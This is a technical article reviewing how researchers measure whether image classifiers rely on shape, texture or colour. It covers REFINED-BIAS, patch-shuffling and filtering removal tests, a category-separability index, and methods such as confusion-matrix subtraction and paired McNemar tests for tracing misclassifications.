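REFINED-BIAS also replaces the shape-bias score. For each image, it ranks all of the network's possible answers and finds the position of the correct one. The score for a set of images is the mean reciprocal rank:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images and $r_i$ is the rank of the correct answer for image $i$. If the correct answers for three images rank 1st, 4th and 10th, the score is

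$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{10}\right) = 0.45$$

Top-1 accuracy would be 33%, and it would stay the same if the last two answers ranked 400th and 900th. The mean reciprocal rank gives some credit for near misses, but an answer that drops from first place to second loses 0.5, about as much as one that drops from second to last.

Kim and colleagues call the score on shape images shape sensitivity and the score on texture images texture sensitivity. They report both sensitivities, along with a preference calculated by dividing one sensitivity by the sum of the two. ResNet-50 has a shape sensitivity of 0.563 and a texture sensitivity of 0.568, which amounts to no preference. On the original conflict images, the same network has a texture bias of 78%.

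### Training, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50s that differed in their training. These five show how far the old score can depart from the new ones:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on conflict images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| Ordinary and redrawn photographs | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
| SimCLR v2, which learns by matching altered copies | 0.59 | 0.43 | 25% |
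| Mixed or partly hidden images | 0.85 | 0.68 | 20% |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

In the table, the network trained on mixed images is much better at both features than the standard one, but its shape bias is slightly lower. Strong adversarial training more than triples the shape bias but makes the network worse at recognising shape. SimCLR v2 prefers shape on the new test mainly because it is worse at texture, so the sensitivities are worth reporting separately.

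To validate the benchmark, the team predicted that four families of training methods would increase the preference for shape and that adversarial training would not change it. Results from REFINED-BIAS matched all five predictions, while results from the conflict test matched only the predicted increase from methods that distort texture. This is weak evidence for REFINED-BIAS because the team judged success against its own expectations. However, the anagram test independently supports the result for adversarial training, since it also showed little or no improvement in the use of shape.

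The two tests' results differ more for training on redrawn photographs, which improved shape sensitivity on REFINED-BIAS but barely affected the anagram score. This is probably because REFINED-BIAS counts local contours as shape, while the anagrams test only how the parts are arranged. Such training may teach a network to use edges without teaching it to recognise whole objects.

Among CNNs with different designs, shape sensitivity rose with the size of the receptive field, the region of the image that can affect a single response in the network. The correlation was 0.94, and texture sensitivity fell almost as consistently. BagNet-33 scored 0.24 for shape and 0.80 for texture, and the 152-layer ResNet scored 0.64 and 0.52. The networks with large receptive fields are also mostly deeper, and Kim and colleagues don't claim that field size is the cause.

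Swin and CMT, two transformers that build up from local to global information, had higher shape sensitivity than a plain ViT. The larger versions scored 0.80 (Swin), 0.89 (CMT) and 0.72 (ViT). These scores can't be compared fairly with those of the CNNs because the transformers also trained on mixed images.

The conflict test gave contradictory results on whether a preference for shape goes with better accuracy. The more accurate networks leaned towards texture among ResNet-50s with different training, but towards shape among different architectures with similar training. With REFINED-BIAS, a preference for shape went with higher accuracy in both comparisons. Among the ResNet-50s, accuracy also rose with sensitivity to shape and to texture, which suggests that using texture well does not reduce accuracy. But the eight networks trained on mixed images were among the most accurate and were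 also highly sensitive to both features, so they may account for much of this correlation.

Kim and colleagues also stored ResNets' numbers at lower and lower precision, from 32 bits down to 2. As accuracy fell, the conflict test showed a growing preference for shape, whereas REFINED-BIAS showed the networks getting worse at both features. A damaged network can therefore look more human-like on the conflict test.

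### The choice of classes

The main weakness of REFINED-BIAS is that it tests shape and texture on different classes. ResNet-50's even score means that it recognises the contours of clocks and hourglasses about as well as patches of strawberry and cheetah, not that it gives equal weight to a strawberry's shape and texture.

The result also depends on which classes the researchers chose. Suppose two of the ten shape classes have a sensitivity of 0.9, and someone replaces them with two that have a sensitivity of 0.1. The average for shape falls from 0.56 to 0.40, and the preference for shape falls from 50% to 41%, although the network hasn't changed.

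Kim and colleagues also tried less distinctive classes. None of the four expected increases in shape preference was statistically significant, while adversarial training, which they expected to have no effect, had a significant one. They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive classes. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it means the scores may not apply to similarly shaped classes, such as bramblings and juncos, which account for many real mistakes.

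The style of drawing also affects the results. Baker and colleagues tested VGG-19 on 40 outline drawings, and the right class was among its top five answers for only two. On the contour drawings in REFINED-BIAS, VGG-19 has a shape sensitivity of 0.61, so the right answer must be in its top five more than half of the time. Both tests remove texture and keep contours, so the choice of objects and the amount of detail in the drawings must make a large difference.

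Finally, no image in REFINED-BIAS contains conflicting features. The benchmark measures how well a network recognises each feature alone, then compares the two results to determine its "preference". Kim and colleagues consider this a more precise measure of preference because it isn't distorted by features that the network can't recognise. But it can't show which feature a network would follow if the two conflicted.

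### What survives of the original finding

The basic result still holds. Kim and colleagues measured a shape bias of 22.2% for ResNet-50 on the conflict images, almost the same as the 22.1% in the original study. The difference between people and networks is also too large to dismiss. The silhouette icons and unclear textures may have inflated people's preference for shape, but people saw the same textured backgrounds as the networks and still chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either feature.

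The anagram test supports a narrower version of the original claim, that standard CNNs trained on ImageNet make poor use of global shape. This weakness isn't specific to CNNs, since the supervised ViT did only slightly better than ResNet-50.

The size of a network's shape bias is much less trustworthy, because it changes with the background and with the clarity of the images.

The broader claim that CNNs depend mainly on texture to recognise ordinary objects needs different evidence, because ordinary photographs rarely contain conflicts between shape and texture. Researchers who weaken one feature at a time have reached different conclusions. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs depend most on local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the damage done by each kind of edit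 and found that five CNNs depended more on texture.

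## Removing shape, texture or colour and measuring the loss

In a removal test, researchers weaken one feature in a set of ordinary photographs and see how much of the classifier's accuracy is left. The usual measure is relative accuracy:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

This method measures a network's reliance on a feature by how much accuracy the network loses when the feature is removed. If a network classifies 90% of the photographs correctly in colour and 81% in greyscale, its relative accuracy is 81/90, or 90%. Burgert and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind, on people as well as networks.

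### Six ways to weaken a feature

The researchers chose two edits for each feature.

Patch shuffling and patch rotation disrupt shape. Shuffling cuts the image into a grid of squares and puts them back in random order. Rotation turns each square in place, so contours no longer meet at the borders. The effect depends on the size of the squares. In an image 224 pixels wide, a three-by-three grid has squares about 75 pixels wide, which can hold an animal's whole head. A six-by-six grid has squares about 37 pixels wide, which cut through most body parts.

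Gaussian blur and bilateral filtering reduce texture. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which removes fine detail but also softens edges. A bilateral filter gives less weight to neighbours that differ strongly from the pixel, so it smooths fur or grass but keeps strong edges fairly sharp.

Greyscale conversion removes colour entirely. Channel shuffling swaps the red, green and blue values, so an orange breast might turn blue.

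To check what each edit removes, Burgert and colleagues compared greyscale versions of the original image $x$ and the altered image $\hat{x}$ using four scores. Two of them measure texture:

- Local variance (LV) is the average variation in brightness within windows of 11 by 11 pixels.
- High-frequency energy (HFE) is the share of the image's energy that lies in fine detail. A Fourier transform, which splits the image into waves of different widths, separates the fine detail from the rest.

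If $\phi$ is either quantity, the score is its value after the edit divided by its value before, with a maximum of 1:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1, \frac{\phi(\hat{x})}{\phi(x)}\right)$$

The other two scores measure shape:

- Edge structural similarity (ESSIM) compares maps of the edges in the two images.
- Gradient correlation (GC) compares how brightness changes from pixel to pixel. If $g_x$ and $g_y$ are the horizontal and vertical changes, it is

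$$\text{GC} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\text{corr}(g_x(x), g_x(\hat{x})) + \text{corr}(g_y(x), g_y(\hat{x}))\right]$$

The researchers averaged each pair of scores over 800 ImageNet photographs. A value of 1 means the edit left the feature unchanged.

| Edit | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Median filter | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
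| Non-local means filter | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Six-by-six shuffle | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Six-by-six rotation | 1.00 | 0.29 |

They used the bilateral filter for their main test because it best balanced removing texture with preserving shape. None of the four scores measures colour, but all were above 0.99 when Jiang and colleagues calculated them for greyscale images, so removing colour seems to leave texture and shape almost unchanged.

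### The same photographs for people and networks

The main test used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people each saw every photograph once, in one of five versions: original, shuffled three by three (to remove global shape), shuffled six by six (to remove local shape), filtered, or greyscale. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. The participant then clicked one of 16 written category names or a button marked "not clear".

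For the networks, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category. They counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total was above 0.5.

The table shows relative accuracy, except for the last column, which gives ordinary accuracy on the original photographs. The researchers trained the standard ResNet-50 themselves, using only random crops and mirror images to vary the photographs. The modern ResNet-50 was trained for much longer, with many more kinds of alteration. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent CNN, and the CLIP model is a transformer.

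| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture reduced | Colour removed | Originals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% | 95.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% | 93.1% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% | 93.6% |

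The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, but only 28% after the six-by-six shuffle. Burgert and colleagues base their conclusion about local shape mainly on these results. That shuffle was also the most harmful edit for people, though it harmed them much less.

Elsewhere, the paper reports the same figures as plain accuracy. They are more likely to be relative accuracy, because otherwise people would have recognised greyscale photographs (99.9%) better than the originals (96.9%).

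Modern training more than doubled ResNet-50's score on the six-by-six shuffle, so the standard version's low score was due at least partly to its training. Other CNNs with elaborate training still scored low, including EfficientNet (24%) and MobileNetV3 (22%). A plain vision transformer scored 64%, about the same as the modern ResNet-50.

The improvement from modern training may have less to do with shape than it seems, because the network may only have learned to tolerate pasted squares. The modern ResNet-50 was trained on images in which a program had erased a rectangle or pasted one in from another photograph. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these changes could resemble the edits in their test.

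The 0.5 threshold also affects the comparison with people, who didn't have to reach any level of confidence. When the researchers accepted the network's most probable category instead, the standard ResNet-50's score on the six-by-six shuffle rose from 28% to 36%, and ConvNeXtV2's rose from 65% to 75%. The ranking of the features stayed the same, but the difference between ConvNeXtV2 and people almost disappeared.

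### Differences between classes

Burgert and colleagues repeated the test for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The average relative accuracy was 24% after the six-by-six shuffle and 62% after bilateral filtering. Shuffling reduced accuracy more than filtering did in 88.0% of the classes and more than greyscale conversion did in 94.2%. Filtering reduced accuracy more than greyscale conversion did in 77.6%.

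Most of the exceptions make sense. Shuffling did unusually little harm to corn, spider's web, zebra, guacamole, stone wall and bookstall, most of which look much the same wherever the squares end up. Reliance on texture was unusually high for the sidewinder, alligator, stingray, bath towel, bolete (a mushroom) and Chesapeake Bay retriever. The classes with unusually high reliance on colour, which include ladle, coffeepot, chain and sunglasses, are harder to explain.

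The loss from filtering was about 20% with 16 broad categories but 38% with 1,000 classes, while the loss from shuffling hardly changed. This is possibly because fine texture matters more for telling similar classes apart. A network can still recognise a snake when its scales are blurred, but it may not be able to identify it as a sidewinder. Texture would then be more relevant to real mistakes than the main test suggests, because most real mistakes are between similar classes. The choice of photographs could also explain the difference, since the 800 in the main test were unusually easy for ResNet-50.

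### Medical and satellite images

The researchers also trained ResNet-50 on five datasets from each of three fields: natural photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial images. Since the datasets have different numbers of classes, they corrected relative accuracy for guessing:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

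With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy, so a network whose accuracy drops from 90% to 50% scores (50 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 50%. A network reduced to guessing scores zero.

On natural photographs, which included flowers and pets, shuffling caused the largest losses, while filtering and greyscale conversion had little effect. On medical images, removing colour caused the largest losses, which is plausible for stained tissue, blood cells and skin lesions. But results varied a lot between the medical datasets. Filtering caused moderate losses on tissue and blood cells and very small ones on retinas and skin, and the chest X-rays were already greyscale.

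Filtering did the most damage on satellite and aerial images, and removing colour also caused a clear loss. Burgert and colleagues point out that many of these classes, such as fields and residential areas, consist of texture-like patterns without a distinct outline.

Part of the difference between fields could come from training. In the main comparison, most of the natural-photograph networks were pretrained on ImageNet, while the others were trained from scratch. When the researchers also pretrained the satellite networks on ImageNet, some lost up to 7% more from shape removal and up to 20% less from texture or colour removal. But natural-photograph networks trained from scratch still relied more on local shape than networks in the other two fields, so pretraining can't explain the whole difference.

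### How much of each feature the edits remove

Shape and texture are hard to compare because the edits aren't equally strong. By the researchers' own scores, the bilateral filter leaves 0.52 of the texture, but the six-by-six shuffle leaves only 0.18 of the shape. Shape could therefore seem more important just because the shuffle removed more of it.

Dividing each loss by the amount removed would still favour shape. The standard ResNet-50 lost about 0.43 points of relative accuracy for each percentage point of texture removed, and about 0.88 for each percentage point of shape. But this assumes that accuracy falls steadily as the edit gets stronger, and it doesn't. Combining two of the paper's tables gives these results for the same network:

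| Shuffle | Relative accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Two by two | 92% |
| Three by three | 83% |
| Four by four | 55% |
| Six by six | 28% |
| Eight by eight | 7% |

With bilateral filtering, the figure was 80%. Texture looks slightly more important than shape with a three-by-three grid, but shape looks more important with a four-by-four or finer grid.

A stronger texture filter wouldn't solve this problem. Burgert and colleagues varied the size of each filter from 5 to 15 pixels and found that the filters that removed the most texture also damaged edges. Box blur leaves 0.19 of the texture, close to the 0.18 of shape that the shuffle leaves, but it also removes nearly two thirds of the shape, so a drop in accuracy could come from the loss of either texture or shape.

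The paper reports two further checks. The first replaced the main edits with Gaussian blur, patch rotation and channel shuffling, and gave similar results in most datasets. The second weakened two features at once, and networks did best when only shape was left intact, worse with texture and worst with colour. But the same imbalance affects the second check, because the images that supposedly contain only shape still have about half of their texture.

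The scores are also hard to compare. The shape scores measure whether the same edges appear in the same places, so they drop when an edge moves, even if it is otherwise unchanged. When Jiang and colleagues shifted a photograph sideways by five pixels, its shape scores fell sharply, although the object was as easy to recognise as before. Shuffling moves nearly every contour but leaves the contours inside each square intact, so the 0.18 probably overstates how much shape is lost.

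The texture scores have the opposite problem. Shuffling adds sharp edges where unrelated squares meet, which should increase both local variance and high-frequency energy. The formula caps the scores at 1, so they wouldn't show any increase.

### False edges and easy photographs

Burgert and colleagues tested whether these false edges could explain the results. They copied the two-pixel-wide lines along the borders of the shuffled squares onto the unshuffled photograph.

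| Network | Grid | Lines only | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50, standard | Four by four | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, standard | Eight by eight | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern | Four by four | 87% | 84% |
| ResNet-50, modern | Eight by eight | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | Four by four | 96% | 86% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | Eight by eight | 91% | 35% |

The full shuffle always did more harm than the lines alone, so the researchers rightly concluded that false edges can't account for the whole effect. But the lines account for a large part of it in both ResNet-50s. On the eight-by-eight grid, the standard version lost 46 points with the lines alone, half of what it lost with the shuffle. On the four-by-four grid, the modern version lost 13 points with the lines alone and 16 with the shuffle. ConvNeXtV2 is better evidence that shape matters, because the lines hardly affected it and it still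 lost 65 points with the eight-by-eight shuffle. The lines also interrupt real contours, as Burgert and colleagues note, so not all of the damage they do comes from false edges.

The choice of photographs is another weakness. The researchers mostly picked those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and added others by hand for aeroplanes, knives and ovens. A photograph that is very easy for a network to classify probably contains several strong clues to the right class, so the network can still classify it correctly when one is removed. This would make reliance on any single feature look smaller than it is in typical photographs.

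The test contains very few mistakes to explain, because the standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the originals correctly and got only about 37 of the 800 photographs wrong. The losses in the table are almost entirely new mistakes caused by the edits.

### Whether the test responds to training

Kim and colleagues object that the test doesn't fully account for low-level texture and still depends on ratios. They also used it to calculate a shape preference for ResNet-50s trained in different ways, and checked the results against the five predictions they had used to validate REFINED-BIAS.

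The test didn't show the expected increases in shape preference. Neither contrastive learning (matching altered copies of an image) nor training that distorts texture changed it significantly. Even training designed to encourage the use of shape didn't increase it. Adversarial training had a highly significant effect, although none was predicted.

This is a fair warning against using the removal test to rank networks by shape preference, but Burgert and colleagues didn't design it for that. They report each loss separately. Shape training might make a network lose more when the shape is damaged, because it has learned to use shape, or lose less, because it has become better at recognising damaged shapes. Kim and colleagues agree with them that the standard ResNet-50 doesn't rely strongly on texture.

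### Comparing edits that do equal damage

Jiang and colleagues tried to solve the problem of unequal strength by measuring how much each edit blurs the differences between categories. Their Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) works as follows:

1. Divide each photograph into 21 overlapping regions of different sizes and measure the amount of detail at several scales in each region and colour channel. The formula for this is fixed and doesn't involve a neural network.
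2. Use the unaltered photographs to find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories.
3. Calculate how far apart the categories are ($S_B$) compared with how spread out the photographs are within each category ($S_W$):

$$J = \frac{S_B}{S_W}$$

4. Apply the same measurements and combinations to the altered photographs and calculate how much of the separation is gone:

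$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

If $J$ falls from 2 to 0.5, the SDI is 0.75. Two edits with the same SDI should remove about the same amount of information about the categories.

The researchers used Gaussian blur to remove texture and replaced shuffling with grid distortion to remove shape. Grid distortion stretches and squeezes the image. Unlike shuffling, it doesn't cut the image into squares, mix pieces of object and background, or create false edges. The researchers applied both edits at many strengths to another set of 800 photographs, assembled in the same way as Burgert and colleagues' set. At equal SDI, all five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

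But most of the reversal was there before any matching. These are the relative accuracies at one representative strength of each edit:

| Network | Blur | Distortion | Greyscale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 64% | 72% | 88% |
| ConvNeXt | 64% | 75% | 90% |
| EfficientNet | 75% | 73% | 94% |
| InceptionV3 | 67% | 70% | 90% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71% | 72% | 95% |

Four of the five networks already did worse under blur, so the change in image edits must explain much of the disagreement with Burgert and colleagues. Gaussian blur removes more texture than the bilateral filter, but by the earlier scores it also removes about a third of the shape. Some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture could therefore come from losing local shape.

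Grid distortion also lowers accuracy much less than its shape scores suggest. At the strength in the table, it leaves 0.22 of the edge similarity and almost none of the gradient correlation, which is less than a six-by-six shuffle leaves on average. Yet ResNet-50 kept 72% of its accuracy under distortion, compared with 28% (standard) or 62% (modern) under the shuffle. Differences in training may explain part of this, but the shape scores don't predict how much accuracy a network will lose after an edit.

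For the SDI, Jiang and colleagues fitted the category-separating combinations to 800 photographs, using up to 512 dimensions, and then measured the original separation on the same photographs. With so many dimensions and so few images, some of that separation is probably accidental, and an edit can destroy accidental separation without removing anything useful. The team found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, but accepts that the SDI doesn't make the two edits identical and that the result depends on the edits, networks, photographs and measurements used.

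The evidence is therefore too weak to rank shape and texture in general. The colour result is more consistent, since greyscale conversion did the least harm to every network that Jiang and colleagues tested. In their tests, transformers kept more accuracy than CNNs on average, 84% against 68% under blur and 84% against 72% under distortion.

### Where local shape and texture overlap

In Burgert and colleagues' main test, local shape is in practice whatever a six-by-six shuffle disrupts, and texture is whatever a bilateral filter smooths away. Much of what other researchers call texture therefore counts as local shape in this test.

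A zebra's stripes repeat, so they count as texture by Kim and colleagues' definition. But they are also strong edges, so a bilateral filter should leave most of them in place. A network that recognised zebras only by their stripes could keep its accuracy after filtering, and the test would show a low reliance on texture. The stripes also survive inside each square of a shuffled image, which may be why shuffling had so little effect on the recognition of zebras.

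Shuffling can also disrupt texture. BagNet-33 classifies photographs using patches 33 pixels wide. The squares of a six-by-six shuffle are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of the possible patches fit entirely inside one square. The rest contain pieces of two or more unrelated squares. Shuffling might therefore lower the accuracy of a network that used only small pieces of texture and no shape at all.

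This overlap makes the removal results easier to reconcile with the conflict test. If the CNNs in that test were following local shape carried over with the texture, they were doing much the same thing in both experiments, and the researchers disagree partly about what to call it. The removal tests are good evidence that a standard CNN doesn't need fine surface detail to recognise most everyday objects, but little evidence against it classifying mainly by small local features such as stripes, scales or beaks.

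The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the three-by-three shuffle, which is also consistent with the earlier evidence that standard CNNs make poor use of global shape. But people kept 96.5%, and they can certainly use global shape. A small loss shows only that the classifier can be accurate without the feature when others are available.

### A separate network for each feature

Instead of removing one feature, Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, trained separate networks on one feature at a time. They first cut the object out of its background and then made three images from it:

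- For shape, they used another network to estimate the distance of each point from the camera, and kept only this depth map within the object's outline.
- For texture, they converted the object to greyscale and joined four square patches chosen at random from inside it.
- For colour, they used phase scrambling, which splits the image into waves and shifts each wave by a random amount. This destroys the layout but preserves the overall colours.

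A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, learned to classify each kind of image. A small final network then combined the features from all three. To find how much shape contributes to class $k$, the researchers calculated how the class's probability $p^k$ responds to small changes in the shape features $V_s$, and multiplied the result by the features themselves:

$$S_s^k = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum \frac{\partial p^k}{\partial V_s} V_s\right)$$

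ReLU sets negative totals to zero. The same formula gives the contributions of texture and colour, and averaging over images gives each contribution for a class or a whole dataset.

Ge and colleagues tested the method on three sets of ImageNet classes that they expected to depend mainly on shape, texture or colour. They also asked 109 people to classify the single-feature images, with two ordinary photographs of each class as a guide. Each cell gives the network's accuracy first and people's second:

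| Classes chosen for | Shape images | Texture images | Colour images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shape (12 classes) | 90% / 90% | 84% / 49% | 71% / 17% |
| Texture (14 classes) | 64% / 33% | 81% / 40% | 65% / 11% |
| Colour (17 classes) | 70% / 32% | 73% / 20% | 82% / 47% |

In every set, both networks and people did best with the expected feature, but the networks also did well with the others. On the classes chosen for shape, the texture network got 84% right, even though it was given only four patches from inside the object. Natural photographs therefore contain several features that are each nearly enough to identify the class, which helps to explain why removing one often reduces accuracy so little.

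The separation is imperfect here too. A patch from inside a car can contain a door handle, which is local shape. Phase scrambling preserves the strength of the waves at every scale, so the "colour" images still carry some information about texture.

Unlike a removal test, the method shows which features are useful for telling the classes apart when a model has to learn from each one separately. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on whole photographs may use these features in different proportions.

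The most useful feature depended on the task. Among vehicles, shape contributed most for boats, and colour for military vehicles, which were always green in that dataset. For a collection of bird species, colour contributed most overall, probably because the birds have similar outlines and feathers. Burgert and colleagues' main test puts all birds in one category, and the standard ResNet-50 lost less than 8% of its accuracy on greyscale images. The model only had to tell birds from other categories, such as bottles and trucks, so colour could still matter a great deal for telling a brambling from a junco.

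## Tracing a confusion between two classes to colour or texture

The class-by-class results of Burgert and colleagues show which classes the network recognises less accurately when photographs lose their colour, but not which wrong class it predicts instead. To explain why a classifier mistakes minibuses for school buses, researchers have to edit photographs of minibuses and count how often that mistake appears or disappears.

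### Choosing a pair

Bennett and Min (2020), in *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications*, looked for causes in the pattern of confusions itself. They trained six CNNs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and calculated how each class's mistakes divide among the wrong answers. If $n_{i \to j}$ is the number of images of class $i$ that a network assigns to class $j$, the conditional rate is

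$$v_{j|i} = \frac{n_{i \to j}}{\sum_{k \neq i} n_{i \to k}}$$

All six networks often mistook cats for dogs and cars for trucks, and vice versa. They also often mistook frogs for cats, but mistook cats for frogs less often. Bennett and Min suggested that two-way confusions arise because the objects look alike, and that one-way confusions arise because of interference from something irrelevant in the picture, such as the background.

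Their evidence for this is weak. They sorted the pairs by eye, and the networks' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. They also took two photographs of ships that VGG-16 had classified as planes and blacked out the parts of the background that influenced the answer most. The network then classified both correctly. This shows that the background can affect the classification, but two chosen photographs aren't enough to establish that it explains one-way confusions in general.

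A one-way confusion can also come from the object itself. American school buses are nearly always yellow, while minibuses come in many colours. A network that relied on colour would classify yellow minibuses as school buses but would be unlikely to make the opposite mistake.

The conditional rate can also hide the direction of a confusion. In the invented table of birds at the start, the network labelled 17 of the 20 misclassified bramblings as juncos (85%) and 4 of the 5 misclassified juncos as bramblings (80%). The two rates are almost equal, but the network mistook 17% of all bramblings for juncos and only 4% of all juncos for bramblings.

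In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) draw the confusion matrix as a graph. Each class is a point, and the thickness of an arrow between two points shows how often the network mistakes one class for the other. A program then groups classes that the network confuses with one another more often than it would if the same mistakes were distributed at random. The graph makes it easy to spot pairs that the network often confuses, even with 100 or 200 classes.

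Many of those pairs have nothing to do with texture, shape or colour. One graph, from an intermediate layer of a ResNet-50, had a strong arrow from "flatfish" to "man", because many of the flatfish photographs show an angler holding up the catch. In another dataset, a transformer often classified convertibles as sports cars, and many of the cars labelled "sports car" were convertibles. It also mixed up tabby cats and Egyptian cats, and "tabby" is a fur pattern that many Egyptian cats have. Checking the labels first should catch problems like these three.

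Maples and oaks are a better candidate. ResNet-50 often confused them, and Fröhlich and colleagues noticed that the maples tended to have red or yellow autumn leaves, while the oaks were mostly green.

### Subtracting confusion matrices

An early method finds pairs that depend on colour without anyone having to guess them first. Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016), in *Colorful Image Colorization*, had trained a network to add plausible colours to greyscale photographs, and they wanted to know what kinds of mistakes it made. They used a VGG classifier trained on ordinary colour photographs and 48,000 of the ImageNet validation images:

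1. Classify the original photographs. For each pair of classes $c$ and $d$, record the share of class $c$ photographs for which $d$ is among the five most probable answers. These shares form the matrix $C_{\text{orig}}$.
2. Remove the colours from the same photographs, let the colouring network add new ones, and classify the results to get $C_{\text{recolor}}$.
3. Subtract the first matrix from the second:

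$$A = C_{\text{recolor}} - C_{\text{orig}}$$

4. Ignore the diagonal and sort the remaining 999,000 entries, so that the confusions that recolouring added most often come first.
5. For the pairs at the top, look at the photographs that had the confusion only after recolouring.

Minibus and school bus were among the most often confused pairs, because the colouring network often painted minibuses yellow. It also gave some animals the colours of a related species, and VGG then classified them as that species.

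The method isolates colour well because the colouring network predicts only an image's two colour channels and keeps the original lightness. Contours and the light and dark detail of every surface therefore stay the same. If "school bus" appears among the answers only after recolouring, the new colours must be the cause.

However, this shows only that yellow paint can produce the confusion. It doesn't show that yellow explains the confusions that were there before, because the fifth step picks out photographs that did not have the confusion in their original colours. To study existing mistakes, a researcher would have to give the objects a neutral colour and look for the entries of $A$ that fall the most.

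The ranking has weaknesses too. Some of the added confusions aren't mistakes, because "school bus" can be among the five most probable answers while "minibus" is still the first. Each class has only about 48 photographs, so a single one changes an entry by about 2 percentage points. Some of the largest of 999,000 differences will therefore be due to chance, and top-ranked pairs should be tested again on new photographs.

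Researchers still compare confusion matrices in similar ways, but the recent examples have other aims. *Photonic Quantum-Accelerated Machine Learning* (2025) subtracts one model's matrix from another's to show which classes the second model handles better. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) comes closer to comparing visual features. It uses a ResNet-50 to identify which of four image generators made a picture, either from the full picture or from estimates of one property:

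| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Full picture | 100.00% |
| Surface colours without shading | 99.75% |
| Depth | 87.72% |
| Layout of the objects | 59.50% |

The paper shows the four matrices side by side without subtracting one from another. The comparison shows how much each property reveals about the generator, but a classifier of full pictures may rely on these properties to different degrees.

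### A paired test on one pair

Subtraction gives only the net change in a confusion, so a closer test has to follow each photograph. Suppose a classifier sees 200 minibuses, gets 176 right and classifies the other 24 as school buses (the numbers are invented). A researcher repaints every minibus in a neutral grey and runs the classifier again:

| | "School bus" after repainting | "Minibus" after repainting |
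|---|---:|---:|
| "School bus" before | 9 | 15 |
| "Minibus" before | 3 | 173 |

The neutral colour repairs 15 mistakes and creates 3 new ones, so the number of confusions falls from 24 to 12. The 182 photographs whose answers stayed the same don't help to decide whether the edit had an effect. If it had no tendency either way, each of the other 18 would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like 18 tosses of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 is

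$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{18}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{18} = \frac{2 \times 988}{262{,}144} \approx 0.008$$

This is an exact version of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation here.

Subtracting the matrices would show the confusion rate falling from 12% to 6%. It would show the same fall if the edit had repaired all 24 mistakes and created 12 new ones, but the p-value would then be about 0.07, which is much weaker evidence.

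The 9 minibuses that are still misclassified need another explanation. Their shape may be enough to produce the answer "school bus", or the classifier may be using something around them, such as a school gate.

ImageNet's validation set is too small for most tests of this kind. It has only 50 minibuses, which would give 6 mistakes at the same error rate. Even if the neutral colour corrected all 6 and caused no new ones, the p-value would be about 0.03. That would overstate the evidence if the researcher had picked the pair from a long ranking, so testing a single pair usually means collecting more photographs of the two classes.

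### A control that keeps the colour

A low p-value shows that repainting changed the answers, but the missing yellow may not be the reason. Repainting also makes the picture less like the training photographs and may leave traces such as smudged edges.

The classifier that Zhang and colleagues used shows how large such side effects can be. These are its accuracies on 10,000 ImageNet photographs:

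| Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Original colours | 68.3% |
| Greyscale | 52.7% |
| Greyscale, after further training on greyscale images | 63.5% |
| Colours copied from a random other photograph | 41.0% |

Removing colour lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 16 percentage points, and further training on greyscale images recovered about 11 of them. So the classifier could make up most of the loss without colour information. It may have been unused to greyscale images, or it may have learned during the extra training to use other features more. Wrong colours lowered accuracy more than removing colour did, so a grey minibus is a fair test only if grey is a normal colour for minibuses.

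The researcher can correct for this with a second edit that does as much damage but keeps the colour. For the minibuses, the researcher could use the same program to repaint the same area in a slightly different yellow, which should leave similar traces. If this lowers accuracy less than the grey paint does on other vehicles for which colour isn't a clue, the researcher could add a little noise until the two edits lower it equally. The researcher would then compare the two edited versions of each minibus photograph.

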